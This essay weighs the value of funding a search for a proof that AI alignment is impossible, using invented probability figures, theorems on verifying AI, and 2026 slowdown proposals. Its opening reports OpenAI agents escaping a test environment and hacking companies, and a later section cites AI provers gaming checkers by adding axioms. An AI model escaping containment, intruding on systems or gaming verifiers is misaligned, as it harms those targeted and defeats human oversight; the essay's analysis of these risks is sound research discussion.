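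In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies. Afterwards Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The same month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and Fortune (2026) reported that two current employees, including Evan Hubinger, confirmed some of what he had said. By then, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI executives increasingly believed they couldn't safely slow the race alone and were asking governments and rivals to impose restraint.

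Most of these people want the option of a temporary slowdown. The July statement, as quoted by Clark, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement doesn't call for a stop or even a pause. This is close to MIRI's second choice, the off switch, but far from its first. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* describes an earlier post in which OpenAI backed coordinated slowing "when needed" and also listed an automated AI researcher among its goals.

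On 30 November, according to The Next Web, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. If alignment is unsolvable and the companies apply the test honestly, they will reach a limit they can never pass, and the scheme will become a lasting halt that nobody voted for. If the test is lenient, they will pass limits they shouldn't. The proposal is therefore worth much more to someone with a high u if an outside body judges the safeguards.

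Congress has begun to consider such a body. The FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in July, would create a national framework for overseeing advanced AI, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2026). Transformer reported in December that a revised version of this bill and two other proposals would each set up a federal regulator and let the government block dangerous models. One of the others, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. None of the three is law, and none would by itself bind another country. The United States and China began a dialogue on AI in September, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks in *AI Safety Newsletter*, but this is a very early step towards the kind of agreement MIRI has drafted.

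These events probably raised b more for a temporary pause than for a lasting halt. They are also weak evidence of what MIRI's own spending achieves, because b measures the effect of one more unit of work. Members of Congress have told MIRI that its book affected their thinking, but an escaped AI agent and a resignation at Anthropic may have done more than any campaign. When donors pressed for evidence of effectiveness during the 2025 appeal, MIRI staff answered that its record was not much of a guide because the planned projects were too different from past ones.

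If AI systems can now do some alignment research for a small fraction of what people cost, as Anthropic's experiments suggest, then a has risen as well as b, at least for problems with a clear score. A funder who updates only b after a year of political news will overestimate how far the balance has shifted. Someone with a u of 0.2 would need political work to be more than four times as productive as research before a lasting halt became the better investment, and nothing that happened in 2026 clearly shows that it is. For someone with a u of 0.8, political work half as productive as research would be more than enough.

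Doubts about solvability might change b, but only if they are widely shared. A government that believed nobody could control a superintelligence would have less reason to want to build one first or to fear that a rival would. Convincing public evidence that alignment is impossible could therefore raise both u and b, which is part of the appeal of funding a search for a proof.

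## The proposal to pay for a proof that alignment is impossible

If convincing evidence that alignment is impossible would strengthen the case for a halt, someone could pay researchers to look for it. In 2023 the LessWrong post *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite* suggested an "Impossibility X-Prize" of perhaps $10 million for a proof of impossibility. The organisation offering the prize would consult experts and define "alignment", "AGI" and any other terms a proof needs. The proposer noted that the prize would be paid only if someone produced a proof.

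The title refers to a calculation from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Its physicists considered whether a nuclear explosion could start a chain reaction in the air and burn up the atmosphere. They worked out that it could not, and the first test went ahead in July 1945. The proposer imagines that the answer had been yes. Governments would then have had to secure the world's uranium, watch for enrichment plants, punish anyone who ran one, and perhaps settle the Moon and Mars. That world would have been frightening, but people would have had a chance of surviving, whereas the first test would have killed everyone if the physicists had never done the calculation.

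The comparison is a good argument for cheap checks before dangerous experiments, but it is less helpful on how to do the checks. The physicists had a precise question about gases whose properties they could measure, whereas nobody has stated the alignment problem that precisely. Careful calculations can also be wrong. In 1954 American scientists wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in a hydrogen bomb would stay inert, so they expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15.

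In the replies to the post, the proposer narrowed the goal. Some alignment is plainly possible, since even a working thermostat is aligned, so the proof should show that nobody can guarantee alignment "all the way up", as systems become more and more intelligent. This is close to Großmann's claim. It is weaker than unsolvability in the sense of u, because people might avoid catastrophe without a guarantee.

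One commenter pointed out that mathematical prizes usually reward either answer, so someone who refuted the Riemann hypothesis would win as much as someone who proved it. The proposer agreed that a proof that alignment is possible should win too. The proposer also hoped that a failed search would still produce clearer demonstrations of why alignment is difficult, or reasons to abandon some approaches. The post gives no estimate of the chance of success, but the proposer said that if a proof would take something like 120 person-months, humanity should not pass up the chance to find it.

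### Other calls to find out

Two years earlier, *What would we do if alignment were futile?* had asked what people should do if they saw good evidence that AGI was coming soon and that nobody would know how to align it by then. (Its author no longer endorses it.) It considered alignment not being solved in time, and one of its suggested responses, spending more on alignment, makes sense only if a solution exists. It guessed that the world spent $100 million a year on alignment and that progress grows with the square root of spending. Raising the budget to $2 billion a year would then fit 22 years of progress into five. The other responses were ways to slow AI down, including export controls, public pressure and the threat of sanctions or even war.

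Most of these measures would be wasteful or destructive if the grim view was wrong, so the author thought it "really important to find out", in a way that smart outsiders could check. A commenter agreed that if the view was right, showing it persuasively would be the most effective thing anyone could do, but was less sure how much disproving it would help. The author replied that a false belief in doom also leads people to waste resources and overlook solutions. Another commenter reported that Yampolskiy thought a proof of impossibility would be highly valuable, because it would direct money towards bans and ways of surviving alongside unaligned AI.

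Remmelt Ellen, an organiser in the AI safety community, has argued at greater length for studying limits. He compares safe AGI to the perpetual motion machine, which inventors pursued for centuries until physics ruled it out. In his view, Open Philanthropy had spent tens of millions of dollars on research that assumes a solution exists. He asked whether it should spend a few million investigating the opposite hypothesis before committing hundreds of millions more.

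Ellen's own reason for pessimism comes from the researcher Forrest Landry. Landry argues that an AI that maintains and extends itself can't track every effect its hardware has on the world, and he expects those effects to drift towards conditions that suit machines and kill people. A critic answered that an aligned AI powerful enough to shape the world would notice the drift and prevent it. Ellen replied that this assumes the control he thinks is impossible.

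Ellen's historical examples are weak evidence for a high u. He correctly notes that people mostly hear about engineering problems that turned out to be solvable, but a list of famous impossible problems is selective in the other direction. But the hedging argument requires only that u isn't negligible and that a study has some chance of settling the question.

Work on limits has continued on a small scale. *Limits to Control Workshop* announced a three-day meeting at the University of Louisville in June 2025, with Yampolskiy, Landry and Anders Sandberg among the researchers. Sandberg planned to talk about theoretical limits to control and ask, "Do any of them actually tell us anything?"

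People can also learn how hard alignment is without a proof. In 2023 a writer on the EA Forum argued that measuring the difficulty might matter more in the short term than trying to solve the problem. The writer proposed measuring it as an "alignment tax", the number of years humanity would take to build AGI if it waited until it was more than 95% confident of safety, divided by the number of years it will take on its present course. The tax would be infinite if alignment were unsolvable. The writer thought that leading AI companies behaved as if the tax were about 1.1 to 1.5, while many people at MIRI gave substantial weight to 2 or more.

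The writer expected that measuring the tax could be much easier than solving alignment, because failures such as deception may appear in small systems that researchers can safely study. If the tax turned out to be very high, a long halt would be the only option left, and governments would need evidence they could understand. A commenter warned that solving easy problems, such as getting language models to say nice things, reveals little about the hard ones unless researchers deliberately look for them.

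### What an answer would be worth

All of these proposals assume that information is worth buying. Its value depends on how often it would change a decision and how much the change would help.

Suppose, with invented figures, that continuing to develop AI is worth 0.7 if alignment is solvable and 0 if it isn't, and that a halt is worth 0.4 either way. If the chance that alignment is unsolvable is u = 0.3, continuing is worth 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 on average, so it is better than a halt. Now suppose people will learn for certain whether alignment is solvable before they choose. There is a 70% chance that they continue and get 0.7, and a 30% chance that they halt and get 0.4. The average is 0.49 + 0.12 = 0.61, so knowing for certain adds 0.12.

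| u | Continuing | Halt | Choosing after a perfect answer | Gain from the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.03 |

The gain from learning whether alignment is solvable peaks at about 0.17, when u is 0.43 and continuing and halting are equally good. At a lower u, people would continue without the answer, so the gain comes from halting when alignment is impossible. At a higher u, they would halt without the answer, so the gain comes from continuing when alignment is solvable. The value of alignment research, by contrast, falls steadily as u rises.

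### A search that may find nothing

No prize can promise a perfect answer. A more realistic search finds a proof with probability q if alignment is impossible, and never finds one if it is solvable. Governments and developers then act on the proof with probability c. If they would otherwise continue, the search is worth

u × q × c × 0.4

At u = 0.3, q = 0.1 and c = 1, this value is 0.012, a tenth of the value of a perfect answer. If there is a 10% chance that anyone acts on the proof, the value falls to 0.0012.

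Small numbers like these could still justify $10 million. In the invented example that introduced the (1 − u) rule, $1 million of alignment research lowered the probability of extinction by 7 in 100,000 at u = 0.3, so $10 million would lower it by about 0.0007. The prize would match that if q × c is at least 0.6%, for example with a 6% chance of producing a proof and a 10% chance that anyone acts on it. The prize's expected cost is below $10 million, because the sponsor pays only if a proof appears. But q must include only the extra chance of a proof that the prize creates, because some people would look for one without it.

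A failed search is also evidence. By the same reasoning as for failed alignment research, but with the opposite effect, finding no proof lowers u to

u(1 − q) / (1 − uq)

The next table shows the result for two starting credences, and the value of the search to someone who will act on it whatever its outcome.

| q | u after failure, from 0.3 | Value of the search | u after failure, from 0.5 | Value of the search |
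|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.012 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.108 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

Someone who starts with u at 0.5 already prefers a halt, so finding a proof would not change their choice. A failed search would change it only if it brought u below 0.43. With q = 0.1, failure lowers u only to 0.47, so the person would choose a halt either way and should pay nothing for the search. A search is useful to them only when q is above 0.25.

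An unclaimed prize should lower u only to the extent that people made a serious attempt that would probably have found a proof if alignment were impossible. If alignment is impossible for reasons that nobody can prove, q is zero and the lack of a winner should not change u. The same is true if the prize attracts only amateurs, or if its definitions are so demanding that nobody tries.

These calculations assume that the person holding the credence also makes the choice, but they are usually different people. Someone with a u of 0.9 would learn little from a proof, so to them the prize is mainly a way to persuade others. If the world would otherwise continue, a proof that stops it is worth 0.9 × q × c × 0.4 to them, three times as much as to someone with a u of 0.3. The proposer also hoped to persuade others, expecting that a sufficiently clear proof would greatly strengthen the pressure to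 regulate companies.

A search could also do harm if people accept a proof that is mistaken or irrelevant. In the example, halting when alignment is solvable loses 0.3. At u = 0.3 and q = 0.1, the search does more harm than good on average if, when alignment is solvable, it has more than about a 6% chance of producing a misleading result that people are as ready to act on as a real proof. The risk could easily be that high if many people want to win the prize and nobody fully agrees on the terms for judging it.

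### Would anyone act on a proof?

The strongest reply to the post concerned c. A commenter observed that nearly every story of AI catastrophe involves someone who launches a system without a mathematical proof that it is safe. If the world could be persuaded not to do this, most of the political work would already be done, and proving that no such proof can exist would add little. The commenter also doubted that "you can't be mathematically certain" would stop a developer who could say "but I'm 99.9% certain".

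This is right about developers who never wanted a guarantee. A proof that zero risk is unattainable does not show whether the risk is 0.1% or 50%, and people accept small risks all the time. To change these developers' decisions, a theorem would have to show that the risk is large.

Another commenter thought it hardly mattered whether alignment is possible. In that commenter's version of the bomb analogy, everyone should already assume that the reaction will ignite the atmosphere unless someone finds a way to contain it, and nobody should start it before then. Someone who reasons this way wants at least a temporary pause, whatever the value of u. But knowing whether containment is possible would still affect how long the pause should last and whether to fund containment research in the meantime.

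The proposer's best response was that a proof could influence people other than developers. A senator could tell a chief executive that neither the company nor anyone else will ever be able to guarantee that humans stay in control. An adviser could tell Xi Jinping that the Communist Party would eventually lose power to its own AI systems. Such arguments could weaken the motive to race. A proof that control will fail would make them much more convincing than a proof that nobody can guarantee control would.

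A commenter then answered for the chief executive that one of the theorem's assumptions doesn't apply to the company's system and another is science fiction. The proposer accepted the objection and planned to work backwards from it to look for a result whose assumptions a company could not easily reject. This is a useful test for any entry, because an error-free proof can still have a c close to zero if its assumptions let everyone claim an exception.

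In the 2021 discussion, one commenter doubted that careful arguments influence governments and expected serious restrictions only after a disaster on the scale of 9/11. Nothing on that scale has happened, but the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 and the warnings that followed have made governments and companies more willing to discuss limits. A proof might therefore have more influence now than in 2023. It would matter most under rules like those Altman and Brockman proposed, if those rules required developers to guarantee safety. It would make no difference if developers only had to show that the estimated risk was low.

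### Why existing theorems have not settled the matter

Researchers have already proved several impossibility results about AI. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, start with one of the best known. They represent the intended behaviour as a judge, a function that takes an AI system's input and output and returns true or false. They then ask whether a verifier could determine, for any AI program, whether the judge would return true for all of its outputs.

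No such verifier can exist. If one did, a programmer could write an AI that ran the verifier on its own code and then did the opposite of what the verifier predicted. If the verifier classified the AI as aligned, the AI would produce a forbidden output. This follows from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that covers any non-trivial question about what programs do. The theorem applies to whether a program ever prints the letter X just as it applies to whether an AI follows human values.

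Melo and colleagues stress that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, and that developers can choose which programs to build. They describe a system that always satisfies the judge by pairing a model that is certain to finish its computation with a filter. The filter runs the judge on each output and replaces any rejected output with a harmless one that the judge is known to accept. The same method extends to larger systems built from parts with proven properties. They acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

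That difficulty is most of the alignment problem. To tell whether a superintelligence's plan for a power station is safe, a judge would need to understand the plan and its consequences. A judge that considers outputs one at a time can also miss harm that builds up across them. Großmann cites work in which people combined individually safe answers to recover harmful information. The construction shows that Rice's theorem doesn't rule out aligned AI, but it doesn't make the remaining problem much easier.

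Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that the restriction to programs that finish only works for one fixed system at a time. An AGI that rewrites its own code keeps becoming a different system, so a certificate for the present version doesn't cover the next. No algorithm can decide, for every self-modifying system, whether safety will survive the next change. Checking all finite systems in advance fails too, because a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot implies that no procedure can confirm every statement that is true of all finite structures. Having a second AGI supervise the first doesn't help, since the supervisor would also need certifying.

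Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a safety certificate can last only if the system's behaviour has stopped evolving, and that such a system is narrow AI instead of AGI. But developers could build a system that installs a change only when it comes with a proof that the system will remain safe, so they don't need a method that works for every possible self-modification. Gumbau Mezquita discusses a technique of this kind, proof-carrying code, but treats it as a sacrifice because every such restriction gives up some freedom to self-modify, some speed or some exactness. The theorems don't establish how much capability a system would lose this way, which is what matters in practice.

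A commenter on the 2023 post raised the same issue, noting that no program can decide whether every other program will halt, but people can settle the question for nearly all useful software. To threaten alignment, a theorem would have to show that nobody can verify any sufficiently capable system, and the commenter knew of no such result. Even such a theorem would leave open the possibility of an aligned system that nobody could verify.

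| What a theorem might show | Effect on someone who accepts a small risk | Effect on someone who requires a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| No method can check every AI system | None | None, if some capable system can be checked |
| No method can check any superintelligence | None, if other evidence shows that the risk is small | Never launch |
| No superintelligence can stay safe | Never launch | Never launch |

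If the standard is avoiding catastrophe, only a theorem like the one in the last row would raise u to 1. The existing results belong in the top row or are attempts at the middle one. Großmann defends worst-case theorems by arguing that a general guarantee has to hold even in rare and difficult cases. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises such a guarantee, but it doesn't show that the worst cases are common among systems people would build.

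A theorem might also cover only one kind of AI. One commenter compared this to learning not to build atom bombs while hydrogen bombs were still an option. A narrow theorem would have little effect on u, but it could still be valuable if it ruled out the way companies train their models today, because they would have to delay or change their methods.

### Cheap proofs and difficult definitions

When the post appeared, finding a proof looked like the expensive part. AI has since changed that for mathematics in general. By January 2026, according to a timeline kept by Lean FRO, people working with AI had proved open problems posed by Paul Erdős, writing the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. An AI system called AxiomProver had also solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam competition, a difficult contest for university students. It might therefore seem that someone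 could get a proof about alignment by asking an AI for one.

Mathematicians agree on what problems like these mean, which is a great advantage. The same is true of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project that wrote a formal statement of the hypothesis for Lean's library, so anyone attempting a proof knows exactly what to prove. Alignment has no agreed formal statement, so an AI has nothing equivalent to work on.

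A computer can check that a proof establishes a statement, but as the university lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* emphasises, it can't guarantee that the statement says what the mathematician meant. An AI under pressure to succeed can exploit this gap. *FVSpec* (2026), a benchmark that turns tests of real software into theorems for AI systems to prove, warns that a system can satisfy the checker by "changing the question", for example by adding an axiom that makes the theorem easy. A competition with $10 million at stake would need human judges to look for such tricks.

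How much they would have to read depends on the subject. *Lean Atlas* (2026) presents a tool that picks out the parts of a formal project that can affect what its main theorems mean, so that reviewers can skip the rest. The tool cut the material to review by 99% in a project on the prime number theorem, which consists mostly of proofs, but by only 27% in a cryptography project, which consists mostly of definitions. A theorem about alignment would probably resemble the cryptography project, because it would need definitions of an AI system, an environment, human interests and harm.

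Formalising definitions can be slow even when experts agree on them. In an online discussion, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard (2025) recalled how volunteers formalised a difficult result for Peter Scholze, another mathematician. The core argument, which was about eight pages long and concerned fairly elementary objects, took them six months. The remaining ten lines, which connected it to the more advanced objects in the original statement, took more than a year. Buzzard added that he had always resisted trusting AI to formalise definitions.

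With alignment, people also disagree about what to define. Großmann separates three problems: choosing whose values or intentions count, finding out what people actually want, and allowing for the fact that their wants change, partly because of AI itself. One commenter on the prize tried to avoid these problems with a minimal definition, under which an AI is aligned if its continued existence never leads to conditions that humans can't survive. Another commenter objected that an AI could cause a catastrophe and then cease to exist, and that an AI that made the Earth uninhabitable in a trillion years might still have been a good outcome.

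q is the chance of finding a definition that experts accept, multiplied by the chance of then finding a proof. If both are 10%, q is 1%. A perfect AI prover would raise the second chance to 100% if a proof exists, but it could not raise q above 10%. At u = 0.3, the search would then be worth at most 0.012, the same as in the earlier example. AI provers would also make it much easier to produce theorems that are correct but irrelevant, which raises the chance of a misleading result.

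AI could still help by exposing flaws in definitions at little expense. Researchers could give a prover a candidate definition and have it look for a trivial system that qualifies. For example, a machine that does nothing satisfies many definitions of safety, and any such definition needs a further condition about usefulness. If the prover quickly showed that no system could qualify, the definition would probably be too strict.

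The proposer thought that getting the definitions and criteria right would be harder than raising the $10 million, and a commenter thought that widely accepted formal definitions would be very valuable even without a proof. This suggests offering a prize for definitions first, which would also show whether a prize for a proof was worth offering.

### Scoring questions by their value

Funders could also compare a search for a proof with other ways of learning about AI risk. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure how informative different questions are. Its researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three highly skilled generalist forecasters, known as superforecasters, and drew up 75 questions whose answers would change the participants' views of AI risk. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, given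 each possible answer. On average, the new questions that would resolve in 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms.

The sample of forecasters was small, and the study measured how much an answer would reveal about extinction, which can differ from how much it would improve a decision. In the earlier example, suppose a piece of evidence is equally likely to move u from 0.3 to 0.2 or to 0.4. It would change the person's credence by 0.1, more than twice the average change from a search for a proof with q = 0.1. But continuing is the better choice at both 0.2 and 0.4, so the evidence would not improve the decision.

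Suppose that a study of alignment's difficulty is equally likely to move u from 0.3 to 0.1 or to 0.5. At 0.5 a halt is worth 0.05 more than continuing, so the study is worth 0.025, about twice as much as the search for a proof. The study would lose this advantage if governments were less than half as likely to act on it as on a proof. A funder choosing between the two therefore has to estimate both how likely each kind of evidence is to appear and how likely governments are to act on it.

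A sponsor can also pay directly for changes in belief. The Future Fund, a charity backed by Bankman-Fried, offered larger awards for arguments that moved its own probabilities about AI further, and arranged for a panel of superforecasters to check its judgements. Such a prize needs no formal definition of alignment and can reward evidence that falls short of proof. However, it rewards whatever convinces the judges, and a large change in belief that altered no decision would earn as much as one that did. A sponsor interested in solvability could instead announce in advance the value of u at which it would switch from funding research to supporting a halt, and reward arguments by how close to that value, or how far past it, they move its estimate.
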